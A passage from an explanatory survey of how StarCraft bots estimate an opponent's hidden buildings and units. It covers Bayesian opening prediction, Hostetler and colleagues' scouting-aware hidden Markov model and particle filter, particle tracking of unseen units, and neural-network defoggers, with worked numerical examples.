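A list of 346 probabilities is awkward to act on, and a player usually thinks in openings. *A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games* adds a variable for the opening, which influences both the tree and its timing. The factors for the tree and the clock become

P(Opening) × P(BuildTree | Opening) × P(T | BuildTree, Opening)

and the program asks for the probability of each opening. The build tree is now one of the variables nobody asked about, so the program adds up over all the trees that fit the sightings:

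P(opening | t, o, λ = 1) ∝ P(opening) × sum over trees that fit of P(tree | opening) × P(t | tree, opening)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the program still has to divide by the total over all openings.

Suppose three openings are equally common and, for simplicity, share the same three curves. A Dark Templar player has a 40% chance of being in tree A and a 60% chance of being in tree B. A robotics player has a 40% chance of being in A and a 60% chance of being in C. A player who expands early has an 80% chance of being in A and a 10% chance each of being in B or C. At 300 seconds, with only the core seen, the Dark Templar opening gets 0.4 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 1.00, or 0.65. The other two get 0.62 and 0.30. Dividing each by their total gives the middle column below.

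| Opening | Core seen, 240 s | Core seen, 300 s | Citadel seen, 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Templar | 28% | 41% | 86% |
| Robotics | 25% | 39% | 0% |
| Early expansion | 47% | 19% | 14% |

At 240 seconds, the expansion is the most likely of the three. A minute later it is the least likely, again without a new sighting. After the scout sees a citadel, the expansion still has a 14% probability, because the player may have expanded and also built a citadel.

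In the real model, each opening has its own curve for each tree, so the same tree can indicate different openings at different times. Learning these curves requires labelled replays, whereas the build-tree model learns from unlabelled ones. Synnaeve and Bessière tested the model on their own clustered labels and on those of Weber and Mateas, and at five minutes it predicted the right opening 62 to 68% of the time.

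### Comparing it with the classifiers

Weber and Mateas's best classifier had a precision of 0.69 at five minutes. The two methods were evaluated on different tests, so they may not be as equal as their scores make them look.

The classifiers had much more information, because each vector held the times of the player's units and upgrades as well as buildings, whereas the Bayesian model used only the current time and which buildings existed. The labels also gave the classifiers an advantage, because Weber and Mateas's rules assign labels by the order in which buildings appear, and a vector of times contains that order.

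However, 0.69 is the score of the best of several algorithms, and the others reached 0.65 and 0.66. Weber and Mateas also, in effect, trained a new classifier for each moment of the game, whereas the Bayesian model learns its curves once and a program can use them at any time. The games may not have been identical either. According to Parra and Garrido's *Bayesian Networks for Micromanagement Decision Imitation in the RTS Game Starcraft*, the opening model used 9,316 game logs from Weber and Mateas's data, while the full collection of 5,493 games contains 10,986 players.

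The methods differ most clearly in how they treat missing information. Weber and Mateas's vectors record both unseen and unbuilt buildings as zero, so a classifier trained on complete games treats every gap in the scouting as a sign that the building is absent. The Bayesian model errs the other way and never counts a gap as a sign of absence, even after thorough scouting. The published scores do not provide a fair comparison, which would require giving both methods the same sightings from real scouts.

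### A prior for one known opponent

A uniform prior over build trees favors paths with more variations. In an invented example, if 40 of the distinct trees in the replays contain a robotics facility and 20 contain a citadel, the model starts out giving the robotics facility twice the probability of the citadel. Synnaeve and Bessière note that a program could instead learn the prior by counting how often each tree occurs.

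A program can do the same with one opponent's past games. Suppose the opponent in the example has played eight games. All eight passed through tree A, seven continued to B and one to C. The program begins with two imaginary games for each tree and adds the real ones, which gives counts of 10, 9 and 3. At 300 seconds, it multiplies each count by the height of the curve:

- A: 10 × 0.135 = 1.35
- B: 9 × 1.00 = 9.00
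- C: 3 × 0.946 = 2.84

The total is 13.19, so the citadel has a probability of 68% and the robotics facility 22%. With the uniform prior, which did not use the eight past games, they were 48% and 45%, too close to tell apart from the clock.

The imaginary games keep the program from ruling out a tree the opponent has never used. Without them, the program would give tree C a prior of zero against an opponent who had never built a robotics facility. If the scout then saw one, every tree on the list would have a probability of zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The more imaginary games the program adds, the more real games it needs before an opponent's habits shift the prior.

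A program can also fit the curves to one opponent, because a bot that follows a fixed script reaches each tree at nearly the same time in every game. Alburg, Brynfors and colleagues (2014), in *Making and Acting on Predictions in StarCraft*, trained a Bayesian network both ways for their bot Odin, a modified UAlbertaBot. The network has a node for each type of building and unit, marked present or absent, and a node for the time, in steps of 1,000 frames (about 42 seconds). Its structure largely follows the tech tree. During a game, the bot sets the time and marks everything it has seen as present, and the network then gives the probability that each other type is present.

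They first trained the network on 442 replays of professional players and tested it in 39 games against StarCraft's built-in opponent. Then they trained it on 387 replays of the built-in opponent and ran a similar test. A prediction counted as correct only if the network gave the true state a probability of at least 75%. The second network was clearly better, with an overall accuracy above 80%, and did almost as well predicting 6,000 frames (about four minutes) ahead. Its accuracy stayed above 90% for most of the game against Zerg but fell below 70% at times against Protoss.

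These percentages include many easy predictions, because almost every advanced building is absent early in a game. This is probably why accuracy was highest at the start and declined over roughly the first ten minutes. The gap between the two networks is more informative than either score, because the test was much the same for both. The built-in opponent follows a few scripts that differ from what professionals do, so a model of professional play describes it only in part.

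Steamhammer applies the same idea to plans instead of buildings. In the 2019 AIIDE competition, it kept records of its last 100 games against each opponent, according to *AIIDE 2019 what Steamhammer learned*. For many opponents, Scott had loaded records of earlier games, which were replaced as the bot played new ones. Those records worked like the imaginary games in the example.

### Using the build tree to predict attacks

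Other models can take these probabilities as input. *Special Tactics* (2012) presents a Bayesian model that predicts enemy attacks and can also help a bot choose its own. It combines uncertain estimates of where the enemy's units are with the enemy's probable tech tree. If Templar Archives have a probability of 10%, for example, and the opponent could not yet have any other source of invisible units, an invisible attack can be at most 10% likely, wherever the enemy army is. *Multi-scale Bayesian modeling for RTS games* extends this to a whole bot, with models for strategy, tactics and unit control that can pass probabilities to one another. It evaluates each model separately, so it does not show how much a wrong build tree would worsen the attack predictions.

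### Where the assumptions fail

A single bell curve fits the timing of a build tree poorly if players reach that tree at two different times. If half of them reach it at four minutes and half at eight, the curve peaks at six minutes, when no player reaches it. This problem is limited, because a player who builds a citadel at eight minutes usually has other buildings by then and is therefore in a different tree from a player who builds one at four.

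The model also doesn't take into account when a sighting happened. At seven minutes, it uses only the current time and the fact that the scout has seen a citadel. A sighting at four minutes would be strong evidence that the opponent had hurried, but the model gives the same answer as if the scout had first seen the citadel at seven minutes. To use that evidence, a program would have to carry its earlier conclusions forward or record the time of each sighting.

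Because the probabilities always add up to 100%, the model can assign a high probability to a tree even when no tree fits well. In the three-tree example, the posterior at 420 seconds is 78% for the robotics facility and 22% for the citadel. The opponent is far behind both schedules, and the robotics facility is more probable only because its average time is ten seconds later. A fuller list would include later trees, which would take up that probability, but the same problem will occur whenever an opponent plays more slowly than anyone in the replays.

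If an opponent has a combination of buildings that never occurred in the replays, the true tree is not on the list. While the scout has seen only part of that tree, the model chooses among other trees. Once the scout has seen enough to rule out every tree on the list, the model has no answer.

Alburg and colleagues' network avoids this, because it has a separate node for each building and can represent any combination the rules allow. But in a network whose links follow the tech tree, the citadel and the robotics facility depend on the cybernetics core and the time, not on each other. Seeing a robotics facility therefore doesn't change the probability of a hidden citadel, even though the opponent has just spent gas that the citadel path needs. The model of Synnaeve and Bessière correctly lowers that probability, because few players in the replays had both buildings early and the trees that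 contain both have late curves.

Neither model accounts for what the player's own side has done. Human opponents who scout an early citadel build Observers much more often than usual, so the probability of a robotics facility should go up if the opponent has seen a citadel in the player's base. Synnaeve and Bessière propose a version with a build tree for each side, in which the bot's tree depends on the opponent's. It would learn from replays what good players build against each opposing tree. This would help the bot respond to the opponent, but the model would still leave out the opponent's responses to the bot. Lorthioir and Inoue (2020) combine Bayesian programming with simulation in *Design Adaptive AI for RTS Game by Learning Player's Build Order*, and stress that players drop goals with little warning and take up new ones because of recent events.

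Deliberate deception is harder still. Synnaeve and Bessière give the example of a professional who builds a gas refinery early, as if heading for advanced units, but collects no gas and attacks with cheap units. The model is right that the refinery exists, but to detect the bluff it would need to know how much gas the workers were bringing in, which is not one of its variables.

### A building the scout looked for and did not find

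The most serious gap comes from the yes-or-no test. In the example at 300 seconds, the scout had seen the core and then died at the top of the ramp, so the player has good reason to worry, and the model gives hidden technology 93%. The model would still give it 93% if the scout had survived, toured the whole base at 300 seconds, and found a pylon, a gateway, a core and plenty of empty ground.

O is 0 for any building the player has not seen, whether the scout searched where it should be or never got there, so the model treats both cases the same. The test rejects a tree that lacks a sighted building, but it never counts unseen buildings against a tree, however thorough the search. Only the clock can make a tree with unseen buildings less likely, and only if the opponent would have reached that tree early.

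As a result, the model tends to assume that an opponent is on schedule. If a typical player has a citadel or a robotics facility by five minutes, the model expects one, and an opponent who is late or has spent the money on something else will seem to be hiding it. A Terran player who trusted the model would keep building turrets and using scans after a scout had shown they were unnecessary. The tests could not reveal this fault because they deleted sightings at random, so a missing sighting never meant that a scout had looked and found nothing.

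A rule that removes every tree with an unseen building once the scout has toured the base would be too strict, because the opponent may have put the building elsewhere or started it after the scout left. How much an unseen building should lower a tree's probability depends on how likely the scout was to see the building if it existed, and the model has no variable for that.

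## Estimating what the scout did not see

A group at Oregon State University added scouting to a StarCraft model in 2012. For each type of unit and building, the model estimates how likely the scout was to see it if it existed, so not seeing it counts as evidence that it isn't there. The group's 2011 model described only how players produce things over time.

### Hidden states that produce units

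Ethan Dereszynski, Jesse Hostetler and colleagues presented the earlier model in *Learning Probabilistic Behavior Models in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2011). It is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a system is always in one of a fixed number of states that nobody can observe directly. The system moves between states with fixed probabilities, and each state makes some visible events more likely than others. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one, not on how the system got there or how long it has stayed.

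In this case the system is a player. Every 30 seconds, the player either stays in the same state or moves to another. Each state has its own probability of producing each type of unit and building during that step. In this invented example there are three states:

| State now | Gateway next | Robotics next | Templar next | Chance of producing a Dragoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
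| Robotics | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Templar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

Suppose the program gives a 100% probability that a player is in the Gateway state. For the next half-minute, the probabilities are 60% Gateway, 30% Robotics and 10% Templar. If the player produces no Dragoon in that time, the program multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing no Dragoon in that state, which is 10% for Gateway, 50% for Robotics and 70% for Templar. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.07, and dividing each by their total, 0.28, gives 21%, 54% and 25%. After another half-minute without a Dragoon, the probability of Templar reaches 38%. This cycle of moving the probabilities forward in time and then correcting them with the evidence is called filtering.

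The program learns the states of such a model from game logs, so nobody has to write a list of strategies. A person can work out what each state means from what players tend to produce in it. The states mostly stand for phases of production. In the group's 2012 model, for example, one state covers the first few steps, when all games look alike, and others cover the production of Dragoons or an Observatory. An opening is a path through several states, and a state with two or more likely successors marks a point where players choose between strategies.

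Hsieh and Sun's state lattice had a separate node for every set of buildings, which left many nodes with few games. In this model, players whose buildings differ slightly can be in the same state, so the program can learn each state's probabilities from more games.

The 2011 model still requires a record of what the player produced in each half-minute. A researcher can get this from a replay, but the player's opponent in a live game almost never can.

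### Counting what exists

*Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012), by Hostetler, Dereszynski, Tom Dietterich and Alan Fern, keeps the hidden states and the 30-second steps. It adds variables for which units, including buildings, exist and which of them the player has seen. Each step has one strategy state and one scouting effort, and the other variables have a separate value for each type of unit.

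| Variable | Meaning | Does the player know it during the game? |
|---|---|---|
| S | the opponent's strategy state | no |
| P | how many units of this type the opponent produced in this step | no |
| U | how many of them exist | no |
| K | how many of them the player has killed | yes |
| E | scouting effort | yes |
| O | how many of them the player saw in this step | yes |

The model describes production as two decisions: whether to make any units of a type at all, and if so, how many.

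P(none) = 1 − ν

P(k units) = ν × Poisson(k − 1; λ), for k of 1 or more

The player makes at least one unit of a given type with probability ν. If so, the number of additional units follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, with an average of λ. Both ν and λ depend on the state and the type of unit. For example, in an invented state where the player produces Dragoons, with ν = 0.8 and λ = 1, the chance of making no Dragoons is 20%, one 29%, two 29%, and three or more 21%.

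Hostetler and colleagues separated the decisions mainly because players usually build technology buildings once or not at all. Suppose players in some state have a 30% chance of building a citadel. An ordinary Poisson distribution has only one adjustable number, so if it gives a 70% chance of no citadels, it must also give a 5% chance of two or more, which is far too high. With ν = 0.3 and λ = 0.02, the chance of two or more is 0.6%.

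A scout cannot see production, only what exists at the time, so the model also needs to track survival:

U now = survivors of (U before − K before) + P now

Each unit the player has not killed has a small probability ℓ of disappearing unseen, for example because the opponent cancels a building under construction. Suppose the opponent had six Dragoons and the player killed two. If ℓ is 1%, there is a 96% chance that the other four all survive. If the opponent then produces two more, they probably have six again.

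Hostetler and colleagues estimated ℓ from replays as (d + 1) / (D + 2), where d is the number of unseen losses of that type and D is the number of steps each unit of the type existed, summed over all its units. Three losses in 398 steps would give 4/400, or 1%. Adding 1 to d keeps ℓ above zero even for a type with no unseen losses in the replays.

### How hard the scout looked

Hostetler and colleagues define scouting effort E as the share of the opponent's main base and natural expansion that the player saw during the step. The natural expansion is the obvious place for a second base, usually close to the main one. Early in the game, players put most of their buildings in these two areas because buildings are easier to defend when they are close together. A scout that dies at the top of the ramp might have an effort of 0.05, and one that sees nearly all of both areas has an effort close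 to 1.

Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals, since a surveyor who finds no frogs in a pond may have missed them. Their observation models estimate separately how likely a species is to be there and how likely a surveyor is to notice it. Hostetler and colleagues applied this idea to StarCraft.

Suppose a Terran player believes there is a 60% chance that the opponent has a robotics facility, and a scout comes back without having seen one. If the scout had a 10% chance of seeing the building, the probability becomes

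0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.94 = 57%

If the scout had an 80% chance, it becomes

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.52 = 23%

The 0.4 in both lines is the chance that there is no robotics facility, in which case the scout is certain not to see one. The build-tree model has no measure of effort, so it would treat the two reports the same.

The chance of seeing a unit does not have to equal the effort. The program learns a curve for each type of unit that turns effort into a probability μ of seeing one:

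μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × E)))

With the invented values a = −3 and b = 6, an effort of 0.1 gives an 8% chance, an effort of 0.5 gives 50% and an effort of 0.9 gives 92%. The program fits the curve to real games, so the curve can stay below 100% even at full effort if players sometimes put that type of building somewhere else. Types with fewer than 100 sightings get the median a and b of the other types, so the estimates are probably least reliable for rare units, including some of the most dangerous.

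For nearly every unit type, more scouting strongly raised the chance of a sighting. The exceptions were two types that are invisible without a detector. For one of them, the Observer, the program wrongly learned that more scouting made a sighting less likely. Hostetler and colleagues attribute this mistake to timing, because Observers usually appear after the period when players scout most.

### Gateways stand together

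Hostetler and colleagues first used a binomial model, which assumes that each unit has the same chance of being seen regardless of how many others the scout has found. The model fits poorly because units of one type tend to be in the same place. For example, workers travel between the nexus and the minerals, so a scout who sees one will usually see most of them.

They replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which has two random steps. It first draws a single probability of being seen, which applies to all units of that type during the step. It then tosses a coin with that probability for each unit. The probability comes from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters:

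α = μ × (1 − ρ) / ρ

β = (1 − μ) × (1 − ρ) / ρ

The drawn probability still averages μ. The new number, ρ, measures how strongly the sightings are correlated. When ρ is near 0, the drawn probability is always close to μ and the model behaves like the separate coin tosses. When ρ is near 1, the drawn probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so the scout sees nearly all of the units or nearly none.

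For gateways, the program estimated ρ at 0.71. Suppose the opponent has four and the scout has seen enough of the base for μ to be 0.5. Then α and β are both 0.204, and the chance of missing all four is

β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × (β+2)/(α+β+2) × (β+3)/(α+β+3) = 0.5 × 0.855 × 0.915 × 0.940 = 37%

Each factor is the chance of missing one more gateway after missing those before it. The scout has a 50% chance of missing any single gateway, but after missing the first, it has an 85.5% chance of missing the next, probably because the two gateways are in the same unvisited corner. If the sightings were independent, all four factors would be 0.5 and the chance of missing every gateway would be 6%.

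| Gateways seen, out of four | Independent sightings | With ρ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 37% |
| 1 | 25% | 9% |
| 2 | 38% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 6% | 37% |

Clustering of buildings can change what a player should conclude from a scouting report. Suppose the player thinks it equally likely that the opponent has one gateway, and is expanding, or four, and is about to attack. The scout has a 50% chance of missing any given gateway, and it sees none. If sightings are independent, the probability of four falls from 50% to 11%, and the player might relax. With clustering, it falls only to 42%. If the scout instead sees exactly one gateway, the probability of four falls to 33% with independent sightings but to 16% with clustering, because the other three would probably have been next to the one the scout saw.

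Clustering varied widely between types. For mobile units, ρ was typically about 0.3, since they often move in groups. For the nexus it was practically zero (10⁻⁸), because players never build two close together.

### A particle filter

During a game, the program must estimate the probability of each combination of strategy state and unit counts. With 30 states, 20 types of unit and ten possible counts for each type, there are 30 × 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many for an exact calculation.

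Once the sequence of strategy states is known, the unit types no longer depend on each other, so the program can track each type's count in its own small table. It therefore guesses many sequences of states at random and works out the counts exactly for each guess. Each guess is called a particle, and the method is a Rao-Blackwellized particle filter, which researchers had already used in areas such as robot mapping.

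1. At the start of the game, the program draws a large number of particles. Each has a strategy state and a table of probable counts for every type of unit, and all have the same weight.
2. Every 30 seconds, each particle moves to a new state, chosen at random with the learned transition probabilities.
3. The program updates the particle's tables. It removes the units the player killed, allows for unseen losses and adds the production that the new state makes likely.
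4. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of what the player saw in that step, given the tables and the scouting effort.
5. To answer a question, such as how likely a robotics facility is, it takes the average of all the particles' answers, weighted by their weights.

A particle filter might start with 1,000 particles, each with weight 1. The opponent has a robotics facility in 600 of them and none in the other 400. (Real particles hold a probability for each count, but this example simplifies those probabilities to certainties.) If a scout with an 80% chance of seeing the building finds nothing, the weight of each of the 600 particles is multiplied by 0.2. Their total weight falls to 120, while the other 400 particles still total 400. The share with a robotics facility is now 120/520, the same 23% as before. The 600 particles remain in the filter and regain their share of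 the weight if a later scout finds the building.

Many particle filters have a resampling step, which copies particles with large weights and deletes those with small ones. Hostetler and colleagues left it out. Players see nothing of the opponent for long stretches of an opening, and resampling could delete the particles for unusual strategies before any evidence arrived. If the scout then found something that only an unusual strategy explains, there might be no particles left to represent it. Without resampling, though, a few particles can end up with almost all the weight after many sightings, so the estimate in effect depends on a handful of guesses.

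Learning the parameters is simpler because a replay shows everything except the strategy states. Hostetler and colleagues could therefore learn the production part separately using expectation-maximization. They estimated ℓ by counting losses and fitted the seeing probabilities to what real players did and did not see.

### What the tests found

Hostetler and colleagues estimated the Protoss player's units from what the Terran player had seen in 509 replays of Protoss against Terran. The sightings missing from their data were ones a real scout had failed to make, usually because it was elsewhere or dead. Synnaeve and Bessière had instead imitated fog by deleting sightings at random.

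They tried the model with 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 strategy states. The results with 25, 30 and 35 were statistically identical, so they chose 30 after looking at what the states contained. All the tests used five-fold cross-validation.

Terran players began scouting seriously at about two minutes. Their scouting effort was highest between about 2:30 and 4:30, then fell to a low, steady level. The tests ended at seven minutes.

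The baseline was a table of averages. If the player had not yet seen any unit of a type, the table gave the average number of that type at that time across all games. If the player had seen one, the average covered only games in which that type appeared. The baseline is hard to beat early in a game because most openings look alike.

| What the program estimated | Compared with the averages |
|---|---|
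| Dragoons and Zealots | better from the start of scouting |
| Probes (workers) | worse for most of the opening, though both errors were small |
| Gateways | clearly worse from about 5:00 to 6:30 |
| Robotics facility, observatory, citadel, support bay | better from the start of scouting, but the averages sometimes caught up near the end |

Most players train workers as fast as they can, so the average worker count is close to the actual count. Players build gateways in two batches, and just after each batch most have a similar number. The averages reflect this pattern because they are calculated by game time, which the model does not track directly.

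They also ran the model without any sightings, using only its estimates of production. Its errors followed a similar pattern to those of the averages but were generally slightly larger. The model's advantage in the table therefore comes from its use of the scouting evidence.

Even good players missed much of what their opponents had built. When a robotics facility existed, the chance that a Terran player had scouted it was 0.37, and for a support bay it was 0.18. If those rates applied to a single scouting trip, a player who put the chance of a support bay at 20% and saw none should lower that estimate only to 17%.

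Hostetler and colleagues tested negative evidence separately, using games in which a given type of unit never appeared. The program predicted how many units of that type there would be by the end of the opening, and its predictions moved towards zero as the scouts kept failing to find any. The effect was strongest for units that are easy to see, such as Dragoons, which come out to attack the scout. However, only 11 of the 509 games had no Dragoons, so that result is based on very little data. For buildings, an unseen robotics facility was more informative than an unseen observatory, because players build more robotics facilities and scouts find them more often.

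### A Reaver drop

Hostetler and colleagues showed how a bot could use the model by following one game in which the Protoss player flew a Reaver behind the Terran defences to kill workers. This attack, a Reaver drop, can be devastating, but a player who expects it can easily stop it. The researchers chose a game in which the Terran player scouted unusually well.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
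| 3:00 | the Terran scout sees a robotics facility |
| 4:30 | the Protoss player builds a support bay and a Shuttle |
| 5:00 | a second scout sees the support bay |
| 5:30 | the Protoss player builds a Reaver |

After the first visit, the model predicted that an observatory or a support bay would appear from about four minutes on. The observatory was more likely because it is the usual next step. The probability of a Shuttle rose with that of the support bay, because Reaver drops need both. The probability of a Reaver rose more slowly, because the support bay has to be finished first, but it jumped after the second visit.

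The Protoss player never built an observatory, so the model's top prediction at 3:00 was wrong. A bot that prepared only for the most likely outcome would have prepared for the wrong one, but a bot that used all the probabilities would have had a reason to scout again. The final warning was less impressive because a support bay has little use except for Reavers. A hand-written rule could have given the same warning at 5:00, half a minute before the Reaver.

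### Where the model goes wrong

Hostetler and colleagues say that most of the model's losses to the averages happen because it does not track time. The next state depends only on the current one, so the model cannot learn that players leave a state at a particular time. Suppose players stay in the first state for about five steps. The model can only represent this as an 80% chance of staying at each step, which gives the right average but also a 20% chance of leaving after one step and an 11% chance of still being there after ten. As a result, it sometimes predicts Dragoons before anyone could have built them.

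The production probabilities also do not depend on what the opponent already has. Almost nobody builds a second observatory, but the model can only represent this by making players pass through the observatory-producing state just once. Hostetler and colleagues suggest making production depend on the current count, which would make the model more complex.

The tech tree is harder to add. If the number of Dragoons depended on whether a cybernetics core existed, the program could no longer track the two types in separate tables, and the particle filter would lose the shortcut that makes it fast. In Scott's procedure for Steamhammer, one sighted Dragoon proves that a core exists. In the particle filter, it only gives more weight to the particles in which the opponent was producing Dragoons, and those often include a core. A bot could run both programs and let the proven buildings override the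 estimates.

The model doesn't represent resources, so within a state, producing more Dragoons doesn't reduce the chance of a citadel, even though the opponent uses the same gas for both. More states could capture some of these trade-offs, but there would be fewer games to estimate each one from. Hostetler and colleagues expect that simply adding states would not work for a full-length game, which would need a model of income and of how the opponent responds to the player's moves.

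The measure of effort records how much of the two bases the player saw in a step, but not which part, and the paper does not discuss the problem this causes. Suppose a scout sits in one place for two minutes and sees the same half of the base in all four steps. If a robotics facility had a 60% chance of existing and each look had a 50% chance of finding it, one look that finds nothing lowers the probability to 43%. The other three looks show nothing new, so the probability should stay at 43%, apart from any change to account for what the opponent may have built in the meantime. But the model treats each step as a fresh attempt with a 50% chance of finding the facility, which brings the probability down to 9%. A program could avoid this by recording when it last saw each part of the base.

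Buildings hidden outside the bases cause a related problem. A scout who tours both bases has an effort near 1, even if the opponent has put a gateway elsewhere. The learned curve accounts for how often the average player does this, but an opponent who does it more often will look safer than they are.

### Following units that walk out of sight

Knowing that the opponent has eight Zerglings is of limited use if the player has lost sight of them. In *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2011), Weber, Mateas and Arnav Jhala estimate where such units have gone. Their particles are much simpler than those of Hostetler and colleagues. Each one marks a position on the map for one enemy unit that the bot has seen and then lost sight of.

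When a unit leaves the bot's view, the program puts a particle with a weight of 1 at the unit's last known position. The particle then moves in a straight line, in a direction that combines the unit's last movement with the direction to a chokepoint (a narrow passage). The program picks the chokepoint in that region of the map that is most nearly in line with the unit's movement. The particle loses some weight at each update. The program deletes it when its weight reaches zero or when its position comes into view, since the bot can then see whether anything is there.

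The weight falls faster for some kinds of unit than for others. In games of Protoss against Zerg, particles for ground attackers last about 22 seconds and those for air attackers about 6, while those for buildings and workers never fade. To estimate the threat in a region of the map, the program adds the weights there to the number of visible enemy units. For example, six Zerglings that went out of sight 11 seconds ago count as about three.

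An ordinary particle filter would use many particles to track each enemy unit that has gone out of sight. When the bot found one spot empty, the particles elsewhere would gain weight. Weber and colleagues use one particle per unit because a player cannot tell one Zergling from another, so when a Zergling reappears, it is unclear which unit's particles to delete. With only one particle, the program drops a unit altogether if the bot finds nothing where it expected that unit, although the unit must still be somewhere.

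Weber and colleagues chose the speeds and decay rates that gave the smallest errors on expert replays. On a scale where 0 means forgetting units as soon as they are out of sight and 1 means always knowing where they went, the fitted particles scored 0.74. Leaving each unit at its last known position indefinitely scored 0.67, so most of the benefit came from remembering where units were last seen. In Terran players' games against Protoss, the two methods were about equal for the first 12 minutes, after which the fitted particles were clearly better.

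Weber and colleagues then played 36 games with each version of EISBot, their Protoss bot, against StarCraft's built-in opponents and three competition bots. The version with the fitted particles won 28. The versions that forgot units, kept them where they were last seen, or could see the whole map each won 24. Four extra wins in 36 games could easily be luck. Surprisingly, the version that saw the whole map did not win the most. Weber and colleagues think the likely reason is that it had no need to scout. The other versions' scouts distracted opponents and drew off some early attacks, so the versions differed in more than what they could see.

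### What the opponent could have produced

A program can also estimate hidden units by ruling out what the opponent could not have made. Stanescu and Čertický (2016), in *Predicting Opponent's Production in Real-Time Strategy Games With Answer Set Programming*, look for the combination of units that an opponent most probably produced in a given period, considering only combinations that fit the rules of the game and what the player has seen. They tested the method in Brood War and Warcraft III.

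In answer set programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and a general-purpose solver finds every solution that satisfies them. Čertický had earlier used it in *Implementing a Wall-In Building Placement in StarCraft with Declarative Programming* (2013), a guide for bot programmers, to place buildings that block the entrance to a base. Čertický argues that placing such a wall is awkward to program in languages such as C++ or Java. With a solver, the programmer only has to describe what counts as a valid wall.

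In a hypothetical example, a Protoss opponent has two gateways, and each had time to produce two units in the past minute. A Zealot costs 100 minerals, and a Dragoon costs 125 minerals and 50 gas. The opponent had at most 600 minerals and 100 gas to spend.

- The gateways allow at most four units.
- The gas allows at most two Dragoons.
- That leaves 12 combinations, from nothing at all to two Zealots and two Dragoons, and the minerals cover every one of them.
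- If the player has seen one new Dragoon, the five combinations without a Dragoon drop out and seven remain.

The program then returns the most probable of the seven. With this method, a single rule captures the trade-off between Dragoons and other uses of gas, which the model of Hostetler and colleagues leaves out. But the answer depends on the facts the program is given. If the opponent has an unseen third gateway, they may have trained four Zealots and a Dragoon, and that combination isn't among the 12.

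A bot can also infer the number of gateways from when units appear. *A Reasoning-based Defogger for Opponent Army Composition Inference under Partial Observability* (Pan, 2020) gives an example from a game between Pan's bot, Halo, and WuliBot, which always rushes with Zealots. Halo had seen three Zealots by 180 seconds and saw two more 40 seconds later. A gateway takes 25 seconds to train a Zealot and trains only one at a time, so a single gateway couldn't have trained both in that time. Pan concluded that WuliBot had at least two gateways, and Halo's scout had seen two.

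The argument assumes that Zealots set off for the enemy base as soon as they are ready, which Pan found to be common among bots. An opponent who keeps finished Zealots at home and sends them out in pairs would seem to have more gateways than they do.

Pan's program forecasts the opponent's army from the number of gateways. It assumes the worst about which unit comes next and subtracts likely losses by simulating any battle it expects. If Halo has played the opponent before, the program can also use the unit counts from those games. Pan tested it on three games against Locutus, one of the strongest bots of the time, and compared its forecasts with the average army of Protoss bots at the same point in a game. In a game where Locutus expanded early, the program's Dragoon forecasts were typically off by 1.7 for the next time step and 3.1 for twelve steps ahead, while the averages were off by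 4.7 and 9.0. In the game where Locutus rushed with Zealots, a small neural network was slightly more accurate than the program for the next step (an error of 0.8 against 1.0) but less accurate for twelve steps ahead (1.4 against 0.8).

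## Neural networks that predict or act under fog of war

From about 2017, much of the research on StarCraft moved from explicit Bayesian models to neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program repeatedly feeds it an input, compares its output with the right answer, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers don't have to list the strategies or write an observation model, but they can't identify the strategies by inspecting the trained weights.

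### Copying what good players build

In *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, Niels Justesen and Sebastian Risi trained a network to predict what a good player would produce next, without trying to infer what the opponent has. They used 789,571 decisions by Protoss players in 2,005 games against Terran.

The network takes 210 numbers as input. Most describe the player's own units, buildings and upgrades, along with what is in production and how complete it is. Only 33 describe the enemy, as counts of each type of unit and building the player has seen. The output is a probability for each of the 58 things a Protoss player can produce.

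Unlike Weber and Mateas, Justesen and Risi kept the fog in the training data. A zero for Templar Archives therefore means, in both training and play, that the player hasn't seen one, and the network can learn whatever caution good players show in that situation. It still can't distinguish a thorough search that found none from a scout that died before it could look around, because the input leaves out how much of the enemy base the player saw.

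The network's first guess was right 45% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three guesses 77% of the time. Always guessing a probe, the most common choice, would have been right 26% of the time. Without the inputs about the enemy, the network's first guess was right 42% of the time, so those inputs added only about three or four points. The small gain isn't surprising because most production decisions, such as building another worker or pylon, hardly depend on the opponent.

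Justesen and Risi then let the network choose what UAlbertaBot produced in games against StarCraft's built-in Terran opponent:

| How UAlbertaBot chose what to produce | Games won |
|---|---|
| at random, using the network's probabilities | 68% |
| the same, with all enemy inputs set to zero | 59% |
| always the network's most probable choice | 53% |
| a scripted Dragoon rush | 100% |

The second row directly tests whether the sightings mattered, but a gap of nine wins over 100 games could easily be luck. The script won every game, partly because the network copied experts who like to expand and play long games, a style UAlbertaBot handles badly.

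A network like this maps sightings directly to a decision without producing an estimate of what the opponent has. *Leveraging Transformers for StarCraft Macromanagement Prediction* (2021) observes that most deep learning systems for the game, particularly those that learn by playing, do not explicitly separate prediction from decision-making.

### The defogger

Gabriel Synnaeve, who had worked on the build-tree model, later worked on prediction with a group at Facebook. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a "defogger", a program that estimates where every enemy unit is, including those in the fog, either now or a few seconds ahead.

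The program divides the map into at most 16 by 16 cells. At intervals of five seconds or more, it receives the terrain, the two factions, and the number of each side's units of each type that the player can see in each cell. It estimates the actual number of units of each type in each cell and, separately for each type, the probability that the opponent has at least one anywhere on the map. Part of the network detects patterns among neighbouring cells. Another part, an LSTM (long short-term memory), carries a list of numbers from one moment to the next, so a sighting from three minutes ago can still affect the estimate.

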